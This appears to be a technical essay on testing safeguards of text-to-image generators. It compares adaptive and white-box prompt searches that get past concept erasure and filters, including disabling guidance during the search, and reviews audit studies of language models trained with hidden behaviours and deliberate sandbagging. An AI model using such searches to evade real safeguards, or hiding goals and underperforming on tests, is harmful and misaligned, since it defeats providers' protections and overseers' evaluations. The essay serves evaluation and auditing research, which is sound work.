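Prompts that have succeeded on several targets may transfer better. ICER took 128 prompts from its adaptive test that had worked on four safeguarded models, then tried them as a fixed set on DALL·E 3 and Midjourney. It reports success rates of 35.58% and 41.35%, respectively, compared with 8.20% and 3.28% for a selection of Ring-A-Bell prompts. The two ICER percentages fit 37 and 43 successes out of 104 prompts, not 128. If the other 24 prompts had all failed, the rates would be 29% and 34%, still well above Ring-A-Bell's.

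An adaptive search also has no natural stopping point, so its success rate depends on its budget. ICER reached 48.71% on ESD after 2,000 steps. When the search continued until 300 steps in a row had found nothing new, the rate rose to 60.94%. On AdvUnlearn, it rose from 17.60% to 27.25%. None of these rates measures the share of prompts that could eventually succeed.

Learning from earlier queries may not help when the tester can make only a few. In ICER's nudity test, a language model with fixed examples did better than ICER for roughly the first 140 steps. A tester limited to 100 queries per service has little reason to build up a store of examples.

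Results are easier to repeat on an open model. Across three ICER runs for nudity, the standard deviation was between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points on each of the six models. On a hosted service, a change to the filter halfway through would alter the later answers and what the search learned from them. The tester should save every prompt and answer in order, since the final prompts don't show how the search reached them.

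If a tester fills the store while testing service A and then reuses it on service B, B faces a more experienced attacker. To compare the two services' rates fairly, the tester should start each search with the same store contents. Reusing A's experience is still a sensible way to look for failures in B if the rates won't be compared.

On ESD, RPG-RT needed an average of 1.64 queries to get its first success for a starting prompt, compared with 5.69 for Ring-A-Bell. But those averages leave out the 9,000 queries RPG-RT used for training. Since it saves about four queries per prompt, RPG-RT would have to handle more than 2,200 prompts to make up for them.

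More queries don't guarantee better results either. FLIRT, an earlier method that also shows a language model its past successes, used 30,000 queries in the same comparison but succeeded on 13.86% of images against ESD, less than half Ring-A-Bell's rate.

At 4 cents per image, 9,000 queries would cost $360, and one AutoPrompt training pass over 100 prompts would cost $2,736. A commercial service may ban the tester's account long before the budget is spent, because these methods send thousands of risky requests. A tester with the target's weights can replace much of this trial and error with a gradient-based search.

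### How public test sets wear out

A fixed set of prompts is useful for comparison only until developers build their safeguards around it. The most direct way to do this is to train a model to refuse or misread the published prompts.

A prompt set can also become less reliable without any such training. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a safeguard, each with a true rate of letting through 10% of prompts like those in a public set of 95. If chance affects each version's score independently, the best of the 20 will typically let through about 5% of the prompts in that set. The developer can publish that version without being dishonest, but its apparent improvement over a rival that also lets through 10% comes entirely from selection.

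Old prompts remain common in research on safeguards. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of explicit content with I2P, which had been public since 2022. Qi and colleagues (2025) used published Ring-A-Bell prompts in their work on SafeGuider, and Farashah and colleagues (2026) reported Ring-A-Bell scores for their erasure method, TEA. Shared prompts make papers easier to compare. A new safeguard that fails on them clearly has a problem, but passing is much weaker evidence that it works, especially if its developers could have tuned it on the same prompts.

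New prompts computed with the same method can show whether a developer has fitted a safeguard to the published ones, just as held-back prompts can after an update. Against AdvUnlearn, published and new prompts had similarly low scores. The released Ring-A-Bell prompts scored 2.11% in the ICER paper, and the prompts that Cao and colleagues appear to have computed themselves scored 0.25%. AdvUnlearn therefore seems to resist the Ring-A-Bell method, not just its published prompts. But new prompts from the same method would have missed the weakness that ICER and RPG-RT found with fluent text.

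### Dividing the queries between the two tests

The fixed set should be run before any adaptive search. Its prompts must reach every target unchanged, and a search could get the account suspended or lead the provider to change a filter before the comparison is complete. Running the fixed set first also prevents the tester from using the search results to drop weak prompts.

The remaining queries can go to the adaptive test, with the same limit for every target. The limit should count training queries, refused requests and repeated images. Before starting, the tester should write down the starting prompts, the contents of the store, the feedback rule and the stopping rule. After the search, the tester should generate new images from the final prompts, because a prompt that the search kept after one lucky image may not work again.

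Suppose a tester has 5,000 queries for each of two models that should no longer produce images in Van Gogh's style. The fixed test uses 3,000 queries to generate ten images for each of 300 prompts. The adaptive test starts from 100 other prompts and spends 1,500 queries on the search, which leaves 500 for checking the results.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, share of prompts with at least one success | 4% | 12% |
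| Adaptive test, share of starting prompts beaten after 500 queries | 10% | 14% |
| Adaptive test, share of starting prompts beaten after 1,500 queries | 35% | 18% |

Model A is better at stopping the prepared prompts, but someone who learns from its responses gets past it faster. A combined score would hide this, so the tester should report the two tests separately, with the number of queries used in each. A company worried about casual misuse might reasonably choose A, while one expecting persistent attackers would have more reason to choose B.

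## What an audit with access to the model adds, and what it costs

An adaptive tester learns about a target one query at a time. A tester who also has the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden image more likely, run the generator without its filters, or retrain it. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need this kind of access even for systems that customers will use only through prompts. The evidence from image generators supports some of their four main claims better than others.

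### The argument for opening the model

Gradients make it easier to search for failures. Casper and colleagues describe many black-box attacks as indirect versions of white-box ones. The attacker either computes an input on an open model and hopes it transfers to the target, or uses many queries to estimate a gradient that could be computed exactly with access to the weights.

Casper and colleagues accept that some methods that don't use gradients are competitive, particularly against language models. A program can change a pixel by a tiny amount but has to replace a whole word, which makes gradients less useful for text. Image generators take text too, and RPG-RT, which doesn't use the weights, eventually got past AdvUnlearn with all of its starting prompts. Methods with and without gradients also find different failures, since gradient searches tend to produce garbled strings while people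 and language models write sentences. They therefore recommend combining the two, for example by starting one search from the results of another.

Access also lets a tester examine the filters and the generator separately, which helps the developer repair the right part. A developer who knows only that certain prompts fail can do little except train on those prompts, which may not fix the cause.

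However, separating the system's parts requires much less access than the weights provide. A log of which safeguard stopped each request would often be enough, as would an account with the filters switched off.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model still has but no longer shows. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which training on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety measures. This matters most when users can fine-tune the model themselves, either because its weights are public or have leaked, or because the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

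Training can also teach a model something new, so the tester needs a control. Suppose a tester trains one copy of an erased model on five Van Gogh pictures and another copy on five pictures by a painter whom the original model never learned to imitate. If Van Gogh's style returns after 50 updates and the other style takes 500, the erased model had probably kept much of what it knew about Van Gogh. If both take about 500, the training probably taught Van Gogh's style from scratch.

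No finite number of queries can guarantee that a failure is absent for every possible prompt, unless the tester makes further assumptions. However, the tester can still use a random sample to estimate a likely upper limit on the failure rate for a defined group of prompts.

Casper and colleagues hope to get stronger evidence from a model's internal workings. Their example is a language model that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier can't predict from the model's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match.

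A tester could try something similar on an erased image generator by training a classifier to tell from its activations whether the prompt named Van Gogh or Monet. If the classifier failed, that would be some evidence that the difference was gone, though a better classifier might still find it. Success would show less, because a model's activations can reflect a painter's name even if the model can't reproduce his style. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these tools are imperfect and that nobody has yet thoroughly analyzed a large model.

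### How much the target's weights helped P4D

P4D needs the weights of both the safeguarded model and an unprotected one. Chin and colleagues compared it with searches that used less information, which gives a rough measure of what each kind of access adds. The table shows success rates in per cent for nudity prompts that the safeguarded models had originally stopped.

| Search | Models it used | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | Negative prompt |
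|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | Unprotected only | 11.91 | 13.73 | 35.71 | 8.13 |
| PeZ, matching a picture through CLIP | Unprotected only | 12.47 | 24.51 | 28.57 | 20.57 |
| PeZ, matching noise estimates | Safeguarded only | 26.59 | 22.06 | 22.32 | 12.44 |
| P4D-N | Both | 50.65 | 25.67 | 34.03 | 25.44 |

On ESD, P4D-N succeeded about four times as often as the CLIP version of PeZ, which never used the safeguarded model. On SLD-Max they were almost equal, succeeding on about 52 and 50 of 204 prompts. This may be because ESD changes the model's weights, so an attacker needs the changed weights to find where the erasure is incomplete. SLD doesn't change the weights, and the unprotected model already contains most of what an attacker needs.

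Textual Inversion did slightly better than P4D-N on SLD-Strong, but it learns an artificial token from sample pictures, and a customer couldn't type that token into a service. P4D's figures may also be a little too low by comparison. The other three rows correspond to whole numbers of prompts and P4D's doesn't, probably because Chin and colleagues removed false alarms only from P4D's results.

Access to the model doesn't guarantee a good search. Chin and colleagues also tried a version that could feed the network any list of numbers, not just those that match real tokens. Every string of 16 tokens corresponds to one such list, so the best list must work at least as well as the best string. Yet this version succeeded on only 13.32% of prompts on ESD, against 50.65% for P4D-N, so it evidently missed solutions that existed.

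A single setting can miss many failures too. P4D-N succeeded on 54.85% of the ESD prompts when it used prompts of 8 tokens, 50.65% with 16 and 59.00% with 32, but at least one of the three lengths succeeded on 77.91%. Part of that increase comes from having three tries. Even so, a tester who ran only one length and found nothing for a prompt could not conclude that the prompt was safe.

### Switching the safeguard off during the search

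Chin and colleagues got better results on SLD by switching off its safeguard while P4D searched for prompts, then switching it on again to test them. They did the same with the negative prompt. SLD's safeguard is extra guidance, which they call a "text filter" although it doesn't block prompts.

| Model | P4D-N, guidance on during search | P4D-N, guidance off during search | P4D-K, guidance on during search | P4D-K, guidance off during search |
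|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 25.67% | 40.98% | 38.69% | 39.11% |
| SLD-Strong | 34.03% | 50.25% | 37.84% | 42.79% |
| Negative prompt | 25.44% | 27.93% | 20.36% | 32.46% |

The success rate rose in all six comparisons, but only three of the increases were large. For P4D-K on SLD-Max, the increase amounts to about one prompt.

Chin and colleagues suggest that the guidance hides useful prompts from the search without making them harmless, an effect they call "information obfuscation". They compare it to a known problem with image classifiers, where some defences appear strong only because they disrupt the gradients that attacks rely on. A white-box tester who left the guidance on would have reported 25.67% for SLD-Max and missed many prompts that work.

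The experiment supports testing components separately, but it doesn't show that the tester needs the target's weights. With the guidance off, SLD is ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.4, which anyone can download, so the better result came from a search that used the target less. When a closed service keeps its generator secret, only the developer can provide a version without the safeguards.

The improvement for P4D-N also weakens one explanation of the earlier comparison with PeZ. P4D-N and the CLIP version of PeZ were level on SLD-Max only while the guidance was on. With the guidance off, P4D-N did much better, so matching noise estimates does seem to help, even when both estimates come from the same unprotected model.

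### Ring-A-Bell against P4D

Comparing P4D, which has access to the target, with Ring-A-Bell, which uses only a text encoder, tests whether that access always helps. In an appendix to the Ring-A-Bell paper, Hsu and colleagues ran P4D-N on their own 95 nudity prompts and scored the results by both papers' rules. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the scoring rules labelled as in the paper.

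| Scoring rule, as labelled | Method | ESD | SLD-Max | SLD-Strong | SLD-Medium | Negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P4D's | P4D-N | 21.05 | 12.63 | 10.53 | 28.42 | 2.11 |
| P4D's | Ring-A-Bell | 35.79 | 42.11 | 61.05 | 91.58 | 34.74 |
| Ring-A-Bell's | P4D-N | 66.31 | 71.58 | 77.89 | 85.26 | 22.11 |
| Ring-A-Bell's | Ring-A-Bell | 55.79 | 57.89 | 86.32 | 100 | 49.47 |

In the rows labelled with P4D's rule, Ring-A-Bell wins on all five models, while in the rows labelled with Ring-A-Bell's rule, P4D-N wins on ESD and SLD-Max. The two labels are probably swapped. Hsu and colleagues describe P4D's rule as the more lenient and write that P4D-N does much worse under their own, Ring-A-Bell's, but the table lists P4D-N's lower scores under P4D's rule. They also write that Ring-A-Bell wins on three of five models by P4D's rule, which matches the rows labelled with Ring-A-Bell's rule.

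Even with the labels swapped, the lower half of the table seems to compare one P4D prompt under a lenient rule with three Ring-A-Bell prompts under a strict one. All five numbers in the last row match the paper's union results, which allow three computed prompts for each original and use Ring-A-Bell's own, stricter rule. Such a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The extra tries favour Ring-A-Bell and the stricter rule favours P4D, so these figures don't show which method did better.

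The upper half is easier to interpret. Ring-A-Bell's figures there match its main results for a single setting under the strict rule, and P4D-N also had one setting. The comparison shows that a method with no access to the safeguarded model (Ring-A-Bell) can beat one that has its weights (P4D-N). On ESD, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 34 prompts and P4D-N on 20. On SLD-Strong, Ring-A-Bell succeeded on 58 and P4D-N on 10.

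The size of the lead is less informative, because P4D tries to reproduce a picture that the unprotected model made. Only 50 of the 95 original prompts gave nudity on that model under the strict rule, so P4D had no nudity to reproduce for the other 45, while Ring-A-Bell adds the concept to every prompt. A fairer comparison would use only the 50 prompts that already gave nudity.

Hsu and colleagues also don't say whether SLD's guidance was on during P4D's searches. That setting made a large difference in P4D's own tests. Ring-A-Bell's lead might also disappear on a generator with a different text encoder.

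### UnlearnDiffAtk and what a fair comparison needs

UnlearnDiffAtk is another white-box attack that researchers often use to test concept removal. It needs the erased model but not an unprotected copy. The tester takes a picture that shows the concept, adds noise to it, and looks for a prompt Q that helps the erased model recognise that noise:

minimise ‖added noise − E′(Q)‖²

Here E′ is the erased model's noise estimate. If the estimate under some prompt is accurate, that prompt probably describes the picture to the model, and denoising with it may bring the concept back. The noise-matching version of PeZ in the table above has nearly the same goal. It succeeded on 26.59% of prompts on ESD, about half of P4D-N's rate, so the unprotected model was a useful guide there.

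Chen and colleagues tested their removal method, TRCE, with UnlearnDiffAtk, which they call "model-aware", and with P4D, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion. In *CE-SDWV*, Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) used UnlearnDiffAtk and Ring-A-Bell to test a method that removes a concept from the encoded prompt without changing the generator's weights.

Running both attacks on one model can show how much a prepared test misses, but only if they start from the same prompts, get the same number of tries and use the same detector. Otherwise the gap between the scores may come from differences in the set-up. The tester also has to decide where the search begins. For CE-SDWV, a search tests the whole safeguard if it includes the step that cleans the encoded prompt. A search that skips this step might find better prompts, as P4D did on SLD, but the tester would have to rerun them with the step in place.

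The tests of erased FLUX models are the clearest comparison of this kind because the tailored attack and Ring-A-Bell started from the same nudity prompts. The tailored attack found far more failures, but unlike Ring-A-Bell it was designed for FLUX, so the gap reflects a better-suited design as well as access to the model.

### Language-model audits with different levels of access

Researchers have compared kinds of access more systematically for language models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have hidden behaviours and measured which tools helped an auditor find them. The 14 behaviours included flattering the user and quietly favouring Russia's interests. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

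The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. Each set-up had 16 runs per model.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model writing many inputs | Black-box | 58.0% |
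| Sampling the user's next message, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the target's answer, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box. Without the helper model, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of their benefit came from trying many varied inputs. The auditor often failed to do this by itself. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the auditor never used it.

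The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools could distract the auditor. When the auditor steered models towards honesty, they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating those faults.

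The choice of tool can greatly change how often an audit finds a behaviour. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. For one such model, ordinary chat revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that picks out concepts in the activations revealed it in 8, one that describes activations in words in 14, and two of the black-box tools with a helper model in 15 each.

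These results don't refute Casper and colleagues' argument for deeper access, because the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested didn't include gradient searches or fine-tuning, which are central to it. Some of the black-box tools also need more access than an ordinary customer gets, since many chat services don't let users write the start of the model's answer. The closest equivalent for an image generator would be an account that lets the tester skip prompt rewriting or set the starting noise. The auditor also had to guess what was wrong with the model, while someone testing for Van Gogh's style already knows what to look for.

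Human auditors have also played games of this kind. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), three of four teams found a goal that researchers had hidden in a model. Auditors did much worse in a later game with a different task.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that hide their abilities during tests (sandbagging). One team trained five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other team had to identify those two. In the first phase it could read transcripts, write prompts and examine activations, and it spent up to 160 hours of staff time. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging.

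In the second phase, the team could also retrain the models. Training on a single correct worked answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. But training sometimes improved the honest models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Black-box methods failed because the first team had trained the sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's answers. Measuring activations worked better, but harmless quirks such as double negatives caused false alarms. With one team of auditors and so few models, the game can't give reliable detection rates. It also can't separate the value of activations from that of prompts, since the auditors had both from the start.

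The retraining result is the most relevant to concept removal. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, through a shallow attempt to remove a dangerous ability. A generator that has only learned to ignore Van Gogh's name is a similar case. Even if retraining reliably brings the style back, the tester may not know whether the model had kept it, so the test needs a control painter.

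### What access costs

Deeper tests take more computing and more skill. P4D would need 100 to 150 hours for 300 prompts on a single model. Casper and colleagues point out that setting up fine-tuning properly can take weeks, so auditors also need the developer's code and settings. Raw activations are also hard to use, and Sheshadri and colleagues had to filter theirs in several stages before the auditor could make sense of them.

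The results apply to one model. After an update, the tester can resend a prepared test set in an afternoon but has to run a gradient search again to find the new version's weaknesses. Scores are also hard to compare between models, because a search may work badly on one of them for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, SLD's guidance lowered P4D-N's score on SLD-Max without making the model safer against prompts found another way.

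The auditor also depends on the developer, who decides when to give access and which version of the model to show. That version may differ from the one customers use. An auditor can check by sending some of the same prompts to the public service, though the service's filters will account for part of any difference. Casper and colleagues add that developers have strong reasons to limit access, since an audit could expose weaknesses and lead to legal claims.

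Leaks are the drawback that developers mention most readily, and the risk remains even when the weights stay on the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues explain that sharing a small part of the weights is probably safe, but that an auditor might be able to reconstruct the weights from some calculations that combine them with activations.

### Giving access without giving the model away

Casper and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. The last column of the table includes difficulties specific to image generators.

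| Arrangement | How it works | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Auditors run their own programs on the model through the developer's servers, without copying the weights | Some results could reveal the weights, and an interface that blocks too much prevents useful tests |
| Stand-in model | Auditors get full access to a mock version, write their tests on it, and submit them to run on the real one | A search tuned on the stand-in may work badly on a generator with a different encoder |
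| Work on site | Auditors use the full model in a secure room at the developer's offices | Travel and staff time, and rules that outsiders have less reason to follow than employees do |
| Contracts and law | Confidentiality clauses, common standards and rules against conflicts of interest | Someone has to enforce them |

Other industries already give outsiders this kind of access. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, who visit nuclear sites in person. In the United States, financial auditors see confidential accounts, and a federal regulator enforces rules on their independence. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

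A research interface also needs a way to settle disputes. A developer might refuse a request because it could expose the weights or a flaw in the model. Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object to particular requests and someone else decides.

Many tests need only part of this access. A tester needs an account without the filter to find out whether it is hiding an unsafe generator. Checking whether a painter's style survives in the weights requires fine-tuning or gradients, which a research interface could provide. The developer has fewer grounds to refuse if the tester requests only the access a test needs.

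Every audit report should state what the tester could do and what they did. Casper and colleagues consider this necessary for interpreting any audit, and warn that a poor audit can create false trust. A reader can't tell from the term "white-box audit" whether the tester ran a gradient search, left the guidance on, or retrained the model. A reader who knew only that P4D had full access to SLD-Max could easily mistake 25.67% for the worst case.

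### Who can get access

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues found no widely accepted rules for audits of AI systems. As far as the public knew, outside auditors of the most advanced closed systems had been given only query access and limited documents from the developer. Developers' programmes for outside testers, such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, offered no more access. Casper and colleagues worried that this limited access would become the standard for later regulation.

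OpenAI sold a fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 at the time, which let customers retrain the model without seeing its weights. A company can therefore offer at least one white-box procedure safely enough to sell it. An auditor would need a more flexible version, with access to activations and gradients.

The developer's consent is no longer an obstacle to auditing open-weight image generators such as FLUX.2 [dev]. The language-model studies described above also used models with public weights. Testers of a closed image service still have to negotiate access. The UK's planned legal defence for authorised testers doesn't by itself give them a model to test.
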